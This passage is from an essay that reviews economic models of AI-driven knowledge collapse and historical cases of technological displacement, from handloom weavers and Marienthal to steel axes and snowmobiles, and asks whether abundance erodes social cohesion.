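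Small differences in effort can decide the outcome. If AI had cut e to 0.62, K would have settled at 62. If it had cut e to 0.58, K would have crossed the line in period 29. After ten periods, K would have been 75 in the first case and 73 in the second, a gap that few real measurements of knowledge would detect.

By period 20, it would take five periods of full effort to lift K back above 60, and people at that point have no reason to make any effort. Suspending AI is meant to give them one. If AI then returned and cut effort to 0.5 again, K would start to fall again, so a permanent cap would have to follow the suspension. The threshold of 60 in this toy example is arbitrary, whereas the tipping point in the full model depends on people's own decisions about how much to learn.

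### Collapse by other routes

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) models AI use as a social dilemma, in which each person does what is best for them and everyone ends up worse off. In the model, people work in pairs and share the result. Each can do their half themselves, give it to AI, or do nothing. Using AI takes less effort, but its work gets worse as more people use it, because new AI systems train on the output of earlier ones and lose the rarer things people used to write. Researchers call this *model collapse*.

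In one modeled case, doing the work yourself costs 2, using AI costs 1.5, and a result made entirely by people is worth 4.5 to each partner. Before AI, everyone does their own work and ends up with 2.5. The first person to use AI gets the same result at a lower cost and ends up with 3, so others copy them. The average rises slightly until an eighth of people use AI, returns to 2.5 when a quarter do, and keeps falling because each person still gains by switching. The population settles with half its members using AI and everyone getting 2.25, a tenth less than before AI.

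Baumann and colleagues prove that whenever people would have done the work without AI, and some still do it themselves once the share of AI users settles, everyone ends up worse off than without AI. At that point, the people who do their own work must do as well as the AI users, or they would switch. But they put in the same effort as before and now sometimes get a partner whose half is worse, so they are worse off, and therefore the AI users are too.

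AI makes people better off when it does tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as transcribing recorded conversations. But habit can undo this benefit if people who use AI for transcripts also get used to using it to write poems. In that case, over a certain range, spending more time on transcripts increases the total loss.

Baumann and colleagues worry about AI that gets worse, whereas Acemoglu and colleagues worry about AI that is very good. So far AI has improved a great deal while its use has grown rapidly, so either the effect Baumann and colleagues describe is weak or other improvements have hidden it. They warn that it may be hard to see early on. But their mechanism doesn't operate if answers stay plentiful and correct, as the erosion hypothesis assumes.

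*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) used the term "knowledge collapse" in April 2024, before either paper appeared, to mean a narrowing of what people know and think worth knowing. In Peterson's simulation, 25 people choose between learning slowly from the full range of what is true and learning more easily from AI samples that leave out anything unusual. By default, the AI covers only the middle of the range, a little over half of it. The simulation rewards people for moving public knowledge closer to the truth, so neglected facts become more valuable and some people go looking for them.

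People don't look hard enough for rare knowledge. On a scale from 0 to 1, public knowledge ends up 0.09 away from the truth when AI is no cheaper than learning the slow way, 0.22 away when it is 20% cheaper, and 0.40 away when it is half the price. The loss levels off unless new generations take over and treat what they inherit as all there is to know, in which case it keeps growing. People who quickly notice what rare knowledge is worth do much better, as do people whose AI covers more. The effect nearly vanishes when the AI leaves out only the most extreme facts.

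Peterson published the journal version in 2025, and other researchers have since extended the idea. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) applies it to public debate, where a few AI systems could influence which topics people think are important. *RAG Collapse* (2026) adds that an article can narrow public knowledge even if a person wrote every word, for example when a critic asks a chatbot which films to put on a list of the best ever made. Software that detects AI-written text would miss such an article.

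| Model | What people choose | What AI does | What goes wrong | What prevents it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and colleagues | How hard to learn | Gives accurate advice about each person's own situation | General knowledge shrinks, and can fall to zero if effort is elastic enough | A cap on accuracy or better pooling; an elasticity below 4 rules out the trap |
| Baumann and colleagues | Their own work, AI or no work | Works cheaply, but worse as more people use it | Everyone can end up worse off on tasks they would have done anyway | A saving in effort that outweighs the loss of quality |
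| Peterson | Slow, broad learning, cheap AI samples or neither | Leaves out unusual knowledge | Public knowledge narrows, and keeps narrowing as generations pass | AI that leaves out little, and people who notice what it misses |

### People who would learn anyway

In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people learn only to make better decisions about their own situation. Real people also learn for enjoyment, for respect, or because a licence requires it. Kallel and El Louadi argue that doctors, lawyers and engineers won't abandon their training just because a machine answers well. Acemoglu and colleagues partly agree, saying that required years of medical training probably make effort less elastic.

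In an online reply, *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that the model leaves out older people. Anthropologists think that grandmothers, who live long after they stop having children, helped early humans survive by feeding and teaching the young. Robbins argues that senior experts keep knowledge alive in a similar way. They teach because they care about their apprentices and their field, so better AI advice doesn't discourage them. With even a few of them, general knowledge could never fall to zero.

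In the toy example, the outcome depends heavily on how much older experts contribute. If they add one unit of K each period regardless of what others do, K never falls below 60 and nobody stops learning. If they add half a unit, K crosses the threshold in period 21 and ends up at 5, which is hardly enough for an active field.

Newcomers who only approve an AI model's repairs won't be able to teach the trade later, so Robbins's remedy may work for only one generation. AI can also weaken the respect that rewards learning, as the case of the retired bird expert suggests.

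People might also notice the problem and correct it. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which copying an AI leaves a population no better off in the long run, unless people can relearn something for themselves after a copied answer fails. This kind of correction helps when the AI's answers are bad, but it does less to prevent the collapse that Acemoglu and colleagues describe, in which people understand the situation perfectly and still cut back on learning because nobody can restore the shared knowledge alone.

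Groups may have a better chance. *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) simulates people who let AI do most of their creative work and people who only take its advice. Within any single population, those who let AI do the work win out because they get better results at once. But a population that only takes advice keeps more variety and pulls ahead after 18 generations. Such groups can win out if the boundaries between groups are strong, as they are in a profession that trains its own members and sets its own standards.

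### Can AI refill the stock?

Kallel and El Louadi think the weakest assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has given biologists a great deal of shared knowledge. AI can also make human effort more productive, for example by helping a doctor write and publish a report on a difficult case.

The original paper partly addresses this. In one extension, AI adds new general knowledge directly, which Acemoglu and colleagues consider realistic where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs. The stock of general knowledge then never reaches zero, but more accurate AI advice still lowers it. However, they hold AI's contribution fixed while its advice improves, and in practice the same advances would probably increase both. In another extension, better AI also improves the pooling of what people learn.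 Their result then holds only if this improvement isn't too fast, and nobody knows how fast it is.

It's also unclear what should count as adding to shared knowledge. In the model, general knowledge is whatever lets people make sense of advice about their own case. The Riemann proof has so far given mathematicians little they can use this way. A chatbot that explains how infections spread does add to general knowledge, which in the model makes further learning more worthwhile. The same product can teach one user and replace the effort of another. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) make a similar point in *Is AI making us stupid?* about experiments on individual skill, where the risk depends on how people use AI.

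My biggest doubt is about the assumption that advice is worthless to someone without general knowledge. That fits a doctor who has to interpret a recommendation, but not the hotel owner, who has a website that takes bookings and never understood payment software. If AI delivers finished solutions, programmers could forget most of what they know and the sites would keep working. The loss of welfare in the model would then mostly disappear. The community of people who understood the work would disappear too, but in the model that community matters only as a source of good decisions. People who worry about social cohesion can borrow the paper's mechanism, but they need a separate argument for why losing the community matters.

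### Numbers nobody has

Nobody has fitted any of these three models to a real community. Acemoglu and colleagues call their analysis "purely theoretical" and don't estimate the elasticity their result depends on. Most estimates of how strongly working hours respond to pay are below 1, so a threshold of 4 looks high. But people may give up studying something a machine does well more easily than they give up wages. The threshold also depends on the assumption that halving effort halves the contribution to general knowledge. If most useful explanations come from people who go deep into a problem, halving effort might cut that contribution to a quarter, and the threshold would fall to 2.

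Kallel and El Louadi suggest measuring how public contributions change as different firms or regions get AI at different times. They admit that people may have moved their discussions to private chats, which makes the drop in questions on the programming forum Stack Overflow hard to interpret. Their elasticity measures how effort responds to AI's accuracy rather than to the reward for learning, so an estimate of it wouldn't show whether a community is above or below 4. They also propose checking whether AI advice gets worse in fields where people have stopped contributing. That would test their version of the model, in which AI draws on the shrinking stock. In the basic version by Acemoglu and colleagues, the accuracy of the advice never changes.

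The economist Fetzer, in *Discussion of “AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse” and the geopolitical backdrop*, suspects that Britain's skilled trades have already gone through some form of knowledge collapse for reasons unrelated to AI. Firms have less reason to train workers who can take their skills to another employer. Fetzer gives no figures, but researchers could test the claim against the trades' records of apprentices and qualifications.

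None of the three models specifies how long its time periods last in real time. Peterson allows a "generation" to mean either a human generation or one round of AI systems feeding on each other's output, which might take months. The fifteen quiet periods of the toy example could be fifteen years or several centuries. Over several centuries, communities would have plenty of time to find new reasons to learn. Over fifteen years, the people who learned their trade before AI would still be at work when K crosses the threshold, and could still teach it.

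## What happened to communities whose skilled work was displaced?

Unlike the periods in a toy model, past displacements have dates. Several times since the 1780s, a machine or a cheaper foreign competitor has taken over work that supported a whole district, and researchers have since measured what happened to pay, riots, marriages, club memberships and library loans. But hardly anyone asked the people affected whether they trusted their neighbours. No earlier machine made solutions fully abundant, because people still had to operate it. The history is therefore most useful for showing how long social ties took to break and re-form, and who was still around when they did.

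### The handloom weavers

In the 1770s and 1780s English manufacturers began spinning cotton into yarn by machine. For a generation, the only practical way to weave all that cheap yarn into cloth was by hand, usually in the weaver's own cottage. According to Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, the number of hand-loom weavers rose from about 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. From 1793 to 1817 they earned on average 93% more than they would have if their pay had stayed at 70% of a building labourer's, as it was around 1770.

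Allen argues that the high cost of hand weaving in this golden age led to its end. The first commercially successful power loom, which William Horrocks patented in 1802, passed the thread across the cloth about 35 times a minute, roughly half the pace of a good handloom weaver. It covered its costs only because hand weaving had become so expensive. Without the boom, Allen calculates, a power loom would have needed about 70 passes a minute to compete, and engineers didn't reach that speed until shortly before 1822. Linen weavers in Ulster, who worked for about a shilling a day, kept their handlooms through the 1840s. Power looms spread there only after the Famine had shrunk the workforce and wages had risen. High pay for a scarce skill gives inventors a reason to replace it, and well-paid programmers are now in a similar position.

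Acemoglu and Johnson (2024) report in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* that a handloom weaver's weekly pay dropped from 240 old pence in 1806 to 99 in 1820 and 75 in 1830, while cotton factory workers earned a steady wage of about 120. An 1835 parliamentary committee reported that a weaver's weekly income bought about 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds by 1818–25. Weavers were petitioning for help and had reason to exaggerate, but observers with no sympathy for them described the same decline. By the 1830s, people commonly said that weavers worked 14 to 16 hours a day, six days a week.

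Yet the number of weavers kept rising, from 184,000 in 1806 to about 250,000 in 1834. Some valued working at home too much to accept factory discipline. Most had nowhere else to work, because the cotton factories had only about 126,000 jobs in 1820 and weren't adding them fast enough to employ the weavers.

The power loom doesn't seem to fully explain the fall in British handloom weavers' pay, which had already dropped by more than half by 1820. Britain had about 14,150 power looms that year. Each ran at roughly the speed of a good handloom weaver, but for longer hours, so together they did the work of perhaps 25,000 people, a tenth of the trade. Acemoglu and Johnson attribute the decline mostly to the machine, but they also note that the trade was easy to learn and cheap to enter, and that thousands of people, including displaced spinners, had crowded into it. The historian E. P. Thompson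 argued in *The Making of the English Working Class* (1963) that the weavers lost the protection of custom and trade unions first. The power loom replaced most handloom weaving later, as its share of cotton cloth rose from 5% to 95% between about 1815 and 1845. If this is right, a skill can lose its value because too many people acquire it, before any machine does the work better.

The earlier displacement of hand spinners had gone much more smoothly because weaving absorbed them. Many economists concluded that mechanization would always go this way. David Ricardo, the most influential of them, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but by 1821 he had added a chapter to his main work retracting that claim. Stone Center's *Industrial Revolution and AI* (2026) attributes his change of mind to what he saw happening to the weavers.

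### The Luddites

The Luddites began breaking machines in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and continued on and off until 1816. The stocking knitters who started it objected to employers who used old wide frames to make shoddy stockings and who hired "colts", workers who had never served a proper apprenticeship. They were mostly not attacking new machines. They were defending the transmission of skill as well as their wages.

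In Yorkshire the Luddites included croppers, who finished woollen cloth by trimming its surface with large hand shears. The work took years to learn, but shearing frames let much less skilled workers do it. The government made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, sent some 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and hanged 17 men at York in January 1813. In 1814 Parliament repealed the sixteenth-century law that had required apprenticeships in many trades. In 1817 the croppers petitioned for help, reporting that 1,170 of the 3,378 men in their trade had no work and 1,445 had only some. The trade disappeared within a generation, and no later trade used their skills.

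The historian Eric Hobsbawm described machine-breaking of this kind in 1952 as "collective bargaining by riot". The phrase fits the Nottinghamshire knitters well, since they sometimes won higher rates. Cohesion is hard to reduce to a simple measure here, because the Luddites trusted each other enough to keep secrets for months while soldiers searched their villages, but there was less trust between them and their employers.

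### Engels' pause

Workers in other trades might have gained what the weavers lost. Allen (2009) found in *Engels' pause* that between 1780 and 1840 British output per worker rose by 46% and real wages by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. In Allen's model, new technology raised the demand for capital, so profits took a growing share of income. Capital owners reinvested these profits, and wages rose once there was enough capital to match the technology.

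Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, argues that the pause in real wage growth has been overstated. Better data show that output per worker rose by only 16% from 1770 to 1820, while real earnings rose by 12%. The main dispute is over labour's share of national income. Allen estimates that it fell from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts estimates that it rose slightly, to 60%. The difference comes largely from which prices they use to adjust wages. Cotton cloth was getting cheaper while food was not, so a mill owner had to sell much more cloth to pay a wage that bought only a little more bread. The price of bread matters for the worker's standard of living, but the split between wages and profits depends on the price of what the worker produced, which Crafts uses.

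Crafts also points out that the population was growing at more than 1% a year, which in earlier centuries would have cut wages by about a quarter. On this view, even a small rise was an achievement. Humphries and Weisdorf (2019) are more optimistic. In *Unreal Wages?*, they use the pay of workers hired by the year and find that older estimates, based on day wages, understate incomes during the Industrial Revolution.

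The optimists and pessimists disagree about an average. Whichever side is right, someone who took up the handloom in 1800 would have spent a whole working life below it.

### Captain Swing

Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of an English farm labourer's winter income. A horse-driven threshing machine raised output per worker about fivefold. In August 1830 labourers in Kent began to riot in the name of a fictional leader, Captain Swing. More than 3,000 incidents of arson, looting and machine-breaking followed across 45 counties. The authorities sent in the army, and judges passed 252 death sentences.

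In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched 60 regional newspapers and a set of farming surveys for records of threshing machines in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of those without one. Because farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying machines, Caprettini and Voth also compared parishes by soil. Wheat was the only grain worth threshing by machine, and farmers grew less of it on heavy clay, so parishes with light soil got more machines for reasons unrelated to the mood of their labourers. These parishes also had more riots after 1830, though not before.

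By this method, one extra recorded machine led to about 6.5 more riots, versus 0.4 in the simple comparison. The larger figure is more plausible given how many machines the newspapers missed. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had ever appeared in an advertisement for one. If the records included one machine in nine, each real machine led to about 0.7 riots, still a large effect.

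The effect of a machine depended on whether labourers had other ways to support themselves. In parishes near a manufacturing town, the link between machines and riots was only a third as strong as in remote ones. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers had kept a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these comparisons suggestive because they couldn't apply the soil method to the smaller groups. An early version of the study, *Rage Against the Machines*, reported that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the areas that rioted, but the published article's conclusions don't include this finding.

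### Marienthal

Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people, depended on a single textile mill until the mill closed in 1929–30. Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel sent a research team there in the winter of 1931–32 and published *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* ("The Unemployed of Marienthal") in 1933. Their study comes closer than anything else in this history to measuring social cohesion directly.

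About three-quarters of the families were living on unemployment relief. They did less with their time, although they had more of it free than ever. Loans from the workers' library fell from 3,503 in 1929 to 1,607 in 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. The Social Democratic Party lost about a third of its local members and other clubs lost more, while associations that offered some material benefit held up better. When the researchers watched people walk down the main street, two-thirds of the men stopped at least twice and only about one in ten didn't stop at all. Women, who still had households to run, moved faster and stopped less. Many of the men who were asked to write down how they had spent the day could account for only a few moments of it.

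Jahoda and colleagues found a tired village, although they had expected that unemployment might make people revolutionary. Of the 100 families they studied most closely, they classed 16 as unbroken, 48 as resigned, 11 as in despair and 25 as apathetic.

The study had no comparison village, and Austria was in a depression. The mill closed because the business failed, and the villagers' skills were still useful to any mill that was hiring. But the study shows that a community's shared life can shrink by half within two years, faster than any of the English evidence suggests.

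### Factory towns since 1990

*When Work Disappears* (2019), by the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compares 722 local labour markets in the mainland United States, some of which had factories that faced heavy competition from Chinese imports between 1990 and 2014. Where the competition hit industries that mostly employed men, young men's earnings fell relative to young women's. More young men were neither working nor studying, and more died early, from causes that included drug and alcohol poisoning. Fewer young women married, fewer had children, and a larger share of children lived with a single parent in poverty. Job losses in industries that mostly employed women did not have the same effects.

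This is strong evidence that losing industrial work can weaken family ties across a whole area, including among people who never worked in a factory. But these jobs were lost to imports rather than machines, and marriage rates are only one part of social cohesion. *Places versus People* (2025), by the same economists and two co-authors, followed individual workers to 2019. Total employment in the affected places more than recovered after 2010, but almost all of the recovery came from young adults and immigrants taking their first American jobs there, mostly in low-paid services. The former factory workers rarely moved into these jobs. They stayed where they were and never fully made up their lost earnings.

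Industrial robots are a closer comparison to AI. O'Brien, Bair and Venkataramani (2022), in *Death by Robots?*, estimated that between 1993 and 2007 each additional robot per 1,000 American workers led to about eight more deaths a year per 100,000 men aged 45 to 54, and nearly four more per 100,000 women in the same age group. Suicides and drug overdoses accounted for part of the increase.

Germany installed far more robots per worker than the United States, but the effects on its workers were milder. *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health* (Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues, 2022) compared the two countries and found that American areas with more robots had fewer workplace injuries but more deaths related to drugs and alcohol. German workers whose industries adopted robots had less physically demanding jobs and fewer disabilities afterward, with no clear change in mental health or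 life satisfaction. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues, 2021) found that each robot in Germany eliminated about two factory jobs, but that service jobs made up for the loss. Workers already in the factories usually stayed with the same employer and did different tasks.

The German factories adjusted by keeping their experienced workers and hiring fewer young people, as the website firm did when it stopped hiring juniors. The young Germans found other work, but the factories had fewer people to train.

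### The telephone operators

The most encouraging study of displacement concerns young American women. In 1920, telephone operators connected most calls by hand, and the job was one of the most common for women in the country. Over the next two decades, AT&T replaced most local operators with dial equipment, one city at a time. The timing depended partly on chance. Lawrence, Massachusetts, for example, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, switched in 1939.

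*Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 2,846 smaller cities, 261 of which switched to dial telephone service by 1940. After the switch, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50% to 80%. This eliminated about 2% of all jobs for young, white, American-born women, the group that AT&T mostly hired. But the employment rate of later cohorts didn't fall. More of them became secretaries, typists and waitresses, and much of the secretarial growth came in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before. The employment estimate is just precise enough to make it unlikely that the lost jobs went unreplaced.

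Women who were already operators fared worse. Ten years later, those who had been over 25 were about seven percentage points less likely to be working than similar operators in cities that hadn't switched. Those who did work were more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation. A 1933 government report followed 78 displaced operators in two cities. After a year, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 had found work elsewhere, many of them at lower pay and after a period of unemployment.

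This evidence supports the adaptation hypothesis well, with two reservations. Feigenbaum and Gross found that the replacement jobs were weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, so recovery depended on other employers hiring. Automation was also gradual. Although a city could lose its operators overnight, the country lost them over several decades. In a companion paper, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, they explain that AT&T took nearly a century to automate the work because almost everything else in the business depended on the operators.

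### Sick clubs, unions and shops

People in industrial Britain also formed new social ties on a large scale. Friendly societies were clubs whose members paid in a few pence a week in return for sick pay and a funeral payment. They usually met in a pub, elected their own officers and fined members who swore or missed a meeting. In 1801 the social investigator Frederick Eden estimated that England and Wales had about 7,200 of them, with 648,000 members. David Green's *Reinventing Civil Society* (1993) gives 6.6 million members of registered societies by 1910. Trade unions, which Parliament had banned until 1824, had about 750,000 members in 1888 and 4 million in 1914. In Rochdale, a weaving town, 28 people opened a cooperative shop in 1844, and by 1900 shops on the same model had about 1.7 million members.

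Some of these ties formed around the machines that had destroyed the old trade. Bessen calculates in *More/Better Machines* that an American weaver in 1902 produced over 25 times as much cloth per hour as one in 1802, and attributes much of the saving in labour to skills that factory weavers had learned. A weaver who could keep seven or eight power looms running was hard to replace. In 1884, Lancashire's power-loom weavers, most of them women, formed one of Britain's large unions.

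Defenders of the adaptation hypothesis can fairly claim all this, but friendly societies were already common before the weavers' decline, so displacement can't have created them. They also grew fastest after about 1850, when wages were rising. A weaver earning 99 pence a week would have struggled to pay the dues. The same thing happened over a shorter period in Marienthal, where clubs shrank just when their members had time for them. People seem to have built new ties once they could afford to, and by then most of those who had lost the old ones had died.

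### Years, generations and a century

How bad the record looks depends on whom one follows, and for how long.

| | Within ten years | After a generation | After a century |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person** | Severe losses for weavers and croppers; moderate ones for telephone operators | Little recovery; American factory workers' earnings stayed down | |
| **Town** | Shared life halved in Marienthal; riots in threshing parishes | Jobs return, mostly for newcomers and the young | Perhaps some lasting traces |
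| **Nation** | Small or no effect on total employment | Slow wage growth in early industrial Britain | Much higher wages, and clubs and unions with millions of members |

*In the Shadow of Coal* (Obschonka, Stuetzer and colleagues, 2018) found that people in English and Welsh districts where large coal-based industries dominated two centuries ago now report more anxiety and lower life satisfaction than people elsewhere. The researchers used the location of coal seams to rule out the possibility that anxious places attracted factories. They couldn't separate the effect of industrial work from the effect of losing it in the twentieth century, so the finding is limited evidence about the effects of displacement alone.

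When communities recovered within one lifetime, the people who recovered were nearly always different from those who had been displaced. The same case can therefore support either the erosion or the adaptation hypothesis, depending on whether one follows the operator or her niece. The croppers lost their social structure and nothing replaced it, but nobody measured cohesion in their villages, so we can't tell whether they meet the full test for erosion. Marienthal meets it for the two years that Jahoda and colleagues could observe, and no case meets it for a whole nation.

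The next generation recovered because there was other work for it to learn. Spinners could weave, and would-be operators could type. Each machine took over a narrow set of tasks and left neighbouring trades open, which AI may not do. However, historians have most closely studied the cases that led to riots and parliamentary inquiries, and trades that faded quietly may have done better.

### Lost income or lost skill?

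Displaced workers usually lose their pay and the use of their skill at the same time, so most of these cases can't show which loss did the damage. The distinction matters for AI because a government could replace the pay.

Threshing is close to a case where workers lost only income. Swinging a flail took strength more than training, and the labourers who rioted were mostly defending their winter wages. They rioted less where they could earn money in a town. Hans-Joachim Voth told the American Economic Association that the more jobs technology destroys, the more important welfare systems become in keeping people from losing too much. Income also mattered in Marienthal. The unbroken families had about 34 schillings a month per adult or the equivalent in children, the resigned 30, the despairing 25 and the apathetic 19. Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter found something similar in *Job Displacement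 and Mortality* (2009), a study of long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in the early 1980s. The workers' risk of death was still 10% to 15% higher twenty years later, and it had risen most for those whose earnings had fallen most.

But money doesn't explain why a free library lost half its loans. Nor does lost skill, since the mill workers knew their trade as well in 1931 as in 1929. The likelier explanation is the loss of the working day itself. Jahoda later argued that a job gives people a timetable, company outside the family, a shared purpose, a standing in the community and a reason to be active, whatever it pays. In 2020 researchers returned to the municipality that includes Marienthal and tested a scheme that offered a job to everyone who had been out of work for a long time. Participants reported more structure in their days, more social contact and more sense of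 shared purpose. They also had more money, so this experiment can't fully separate the two either. (Cash payments to people who don't have to work come closer to doing so.)

The German factory workers are the best available case of people who kept their income but lost their old tasks. They showed no measurable harm to their mental health or life satisfaction, but they also kept their employer and workmates, and somebody still needed their work. The stocking knitters of 1811 said they cared about apprenticeship in its own right, but unapprenticed workers were also undercutting their pay. No study in this record follows people who kept their full pay while nobody needed anything they could do, as would be the case for the website programmers on a salary for life.

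## Does plenty itself dissolve social order?

A better test of whether abundance itself does harm is to look at places where people got more of something useful and kept their livelihoods. The most famous case involves axes.

In *Steel Axes for Stone-Age Australians* (1952), the American anthropologist Lauriston Sharp argued that handing out large numbers of steel axes, a better tool than stone ones, was breaking down the society of the Yir Yoront, an Aboriginal group. He had spent 29 months between 1933 and 1935 with them and neighbouring groups on the western side of Cape York Peninsula, in far northern Australia. Generations of students have read the study, which also appeared in Spicer's *Human Problems in Technological Change*, a casebook from a Cornell University programme on bringing modern farming, industry and medicine to areas that lacked them.

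### The borrowed axe

The stone for Yir Yoront axes came from quarries about 650 km to the south, but nobody travelled that far for it. Each man traded with partners in other groups, giving them spears tipped with stingray barbs for axe heads, and the heads gained value with every exchange on the way north. The trading took place at large ceremonies, so the need for axes gave people one more reason to attend.

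Older men controlled this trade and owned the finished axes, but women and younger men needed them for everyday tasks such as cutting firewood. They had to borrow from an older male relative, and kinship determined whom they could ask. Sharp thought that this borrowing constantly reminded people of their place by age, sex and family. In myth, the axe belonged to the Sunlit Cloud Iguana clan, and many clan members took their names from its story.

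Some steel hatchets arrived through the old trading routes, but most came from an Anglican mission on the Mitchell River. Missionaries sold them, paid for work with them, and gave them to anyone they thought deserving, including women and children. Older men distrusted the missionaries and often went without, so they now had to borrow from women and younger relatives. Men had less use for their trading partners and less reason to go to the ceremonies. Nobody could say whether the steel axe belonged to the clan of the stone axe or to the Ghost clan, to which people had already assigned Europeans. Sharp expected such puzzles to pile up until people gave up their beliefs altogether, and wrote that the steel axe was "hacking at the supports of the entire cultural system".

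The new axe kept its edge and was easy to sharpen, and Sharp reported no technical trouble with it. The harm he described arose because the axe removed other people's need for older men, as the erosion hypothesis would predict. This also freed women and younger men. A structure that depends on scarcity can be unfair to the people who have to borrow, and measuring cohesion by how smoothly they defer to their elders would miss that unfairness.

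### Taylor's return

John Taylor, an Australian anthropologist who had found Sharp's study exciting as a student, went to find out what had become of the people in it. He worked between 1968 and 1975 at Edward River, a settlement of about 280 people that the Anglicans had founded in 1938. Taylor (1984), in *Of acts and axes*, reported that the collapse had not happened. He went back to Edward River in 1988.

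Taylor's later article *Goods and Gods* gives the clearest evidence. Adults and children could name their main totems without hesitation, and travellers still performed the old rites when they brought a newcomer onto a clan's land. Women still borrowed axes from the men, who owned them. But the last initiation ceremony took place in 1946, and people no longer performed rites to increase the supply of animals and plants, since most of their food came from the store. However, they had invented a major new ceremony. People used to abandon a hut after a death, but the government's prefabricated houses were too valuable to abandon. They therefore developed a "house opening", with a feast, dances in the style of the Torres Strait Islands and dances from the old initiation rites, after which a new family could move in.

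They also included Europeans in their myths. In one story, two brothers set fire to a large grass shelter full of sleeping people. Those who jumped out first, unburnt, became white people, and the others became the ancestors of other peoples, depending on how badly they were burnt. They didn't feel they had to find a clan for every new object, either. When Taylor asked about the origin of wild pigs, a man told him there was no story place for them on the reserve, but that there must be one somewhere and a white man probably had it.

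Taylor thinks Sharp went wrong by treating one clan's list of totems as typical. That clan had about 40 people and more than 220 recorded totems. If the other 25 clans had as many, there would have been about 5,000 totems covering almost everything in the world, with no space for anything new. Taylor never found a list nearly that long. He argues that the totems mainly recorded clans' claims to land, which a new tool doesn't threaten. On this reading, the anxiety Sharp saw was a temporary worry about how to get a steady supply of European goods, and people solved it by inviting missionaries to settle.

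This is a strong case against a collapse of belief, but we can learn less from it about cohesion. By 1988 Edward River had widespread alcohol abuse, theft, rape, neglect of children and old people, and fights that quite often ended in a killing. Taylor doesn't try to explain these problems. A defender of Sharp could argue that the breakdown came late.

By then, though, axes were a small part of what had happened to these people. In the 1860s a party of drovers had shot at least 30 Aboriginal people in a single clash at the Mitchell River. Queensland law later gave officials power over who could live on the reserves and over many residents' property. In 1967 a state department took over Edward River from the church and organised the men into work gangs with a chain of command. Within the gangs, people accepted orders from Europeans but not from one another, because the gangs conflicted with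 the authority of kin. As a result, the outsiders whose official aim was to make themselves unnecessary became permanent, which is at least as plausible a source of trouble as the axes. Taylor calls this a niche that Edward River people helped to create to protect their own values.

The Siane of highland New Guinea come closer to a test of steel alone, because steel tools reached them through their neighbours about 12 years before Europeans had any direct effect on their lives. Steel replaced stone within about 20 years and cut the share of men's working time spent getting food from about 80% to about half. Men used much of the time they saved for more ceremonies, politics and fighting, and clans exchanged more valuables with each other.

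In South America, the dangerous period seems to have come while steel was still scarce. *The revolution of the ax*, a 1959 article, describes how a steel axe let a man clear a larger garden, so his group ate better, lost fewer infants and grew strong enough to frighten its neighbours. Groups without steel had good reason to want it. Some raided for axes, some hunted slaves to trade for them, and one tried to keep a missionary's whole supply for itself.

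### Snowmobiles

The Skolt Sámi of Sevettijärvi, in north-east Finland, lived largely by herding reindeer. Pertti Pelto writes in *The Snowmobile Revolution* (1973) that the first snowmobile arrived there in the early 1960s and that nearly all 72 households had one by 1971. A shopping trip that had taken three days by reindeer sled took about five hours by snowmobile.

Snowmobiles also made herding faster, but herders had to sell animals or find paid work to pay for the machines, fuel and repairs. The noise and chasing disturbed the herds, and fewer calves survived. Over about a decade, the average household's herd fell from 52 reindeer to 12. The Skolts had been fairly equal, but about two-thirds of households gave up herding, and a single family that had bought machines early came to own about a third of the animals.

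Herding skill still mattered, but a household without money could no longer use it. Pelto called the wider change "delocalization", meaning that people come to rely on energy and equipment from far away. Herders who had once tamed another reindeer when they needed one now depended on petrol, which they couldn't make themselves.

The study has gaps as evidence about cohesion. Pelto documented reindeer and machines more carefully than friendships, and faster travel made visiting easier. The Skolts were also already recovering from an upheaval, because Finland had resettled them after the Soviet Union took their old territory in the Second World War. Finnish welfare payments cushioned the families who left herding. Still, the inequality grew within ten years, without any conquest or missionary work that could explain it.

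### An extra channel

Entertainment became plentiful in rural Indonesia as private television spread. Until 1993 most of the country had one channel, run by the government, but the number of national channels later grew to 11. Mountains block broadcast signals, so similar villages in the same district can receive different numbers of channels. *Do Television and Radio Destroy Social Capital?* (Olken, 2009) used this variation to compare villages, drawing on a 2003–04 survey of more than 600 villages in East and Central Java. After Olken dropped two areas with extreme reception, the number of channels was largely unrelated to the villages' characteristics in 1990, before private television.

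Each extra television channel was associated with about 14 more minutes a day of television and radio. Radio reception follows much the same pattern as television reception, so the study can't separate their effects. The average village had 179 groups, from Koran study circles to neighbourhood associations, or one for every 15 adults. An extra channel was associated with about 7% fewer groups and 11% lower attendance per adult. Savings clubs, whose members pay into a common pot and take turns collecting it, fell by 14%, while religious groups hardly changed. Informal visits to friends seemed to fall as well, so they weren't replacing group meetings.

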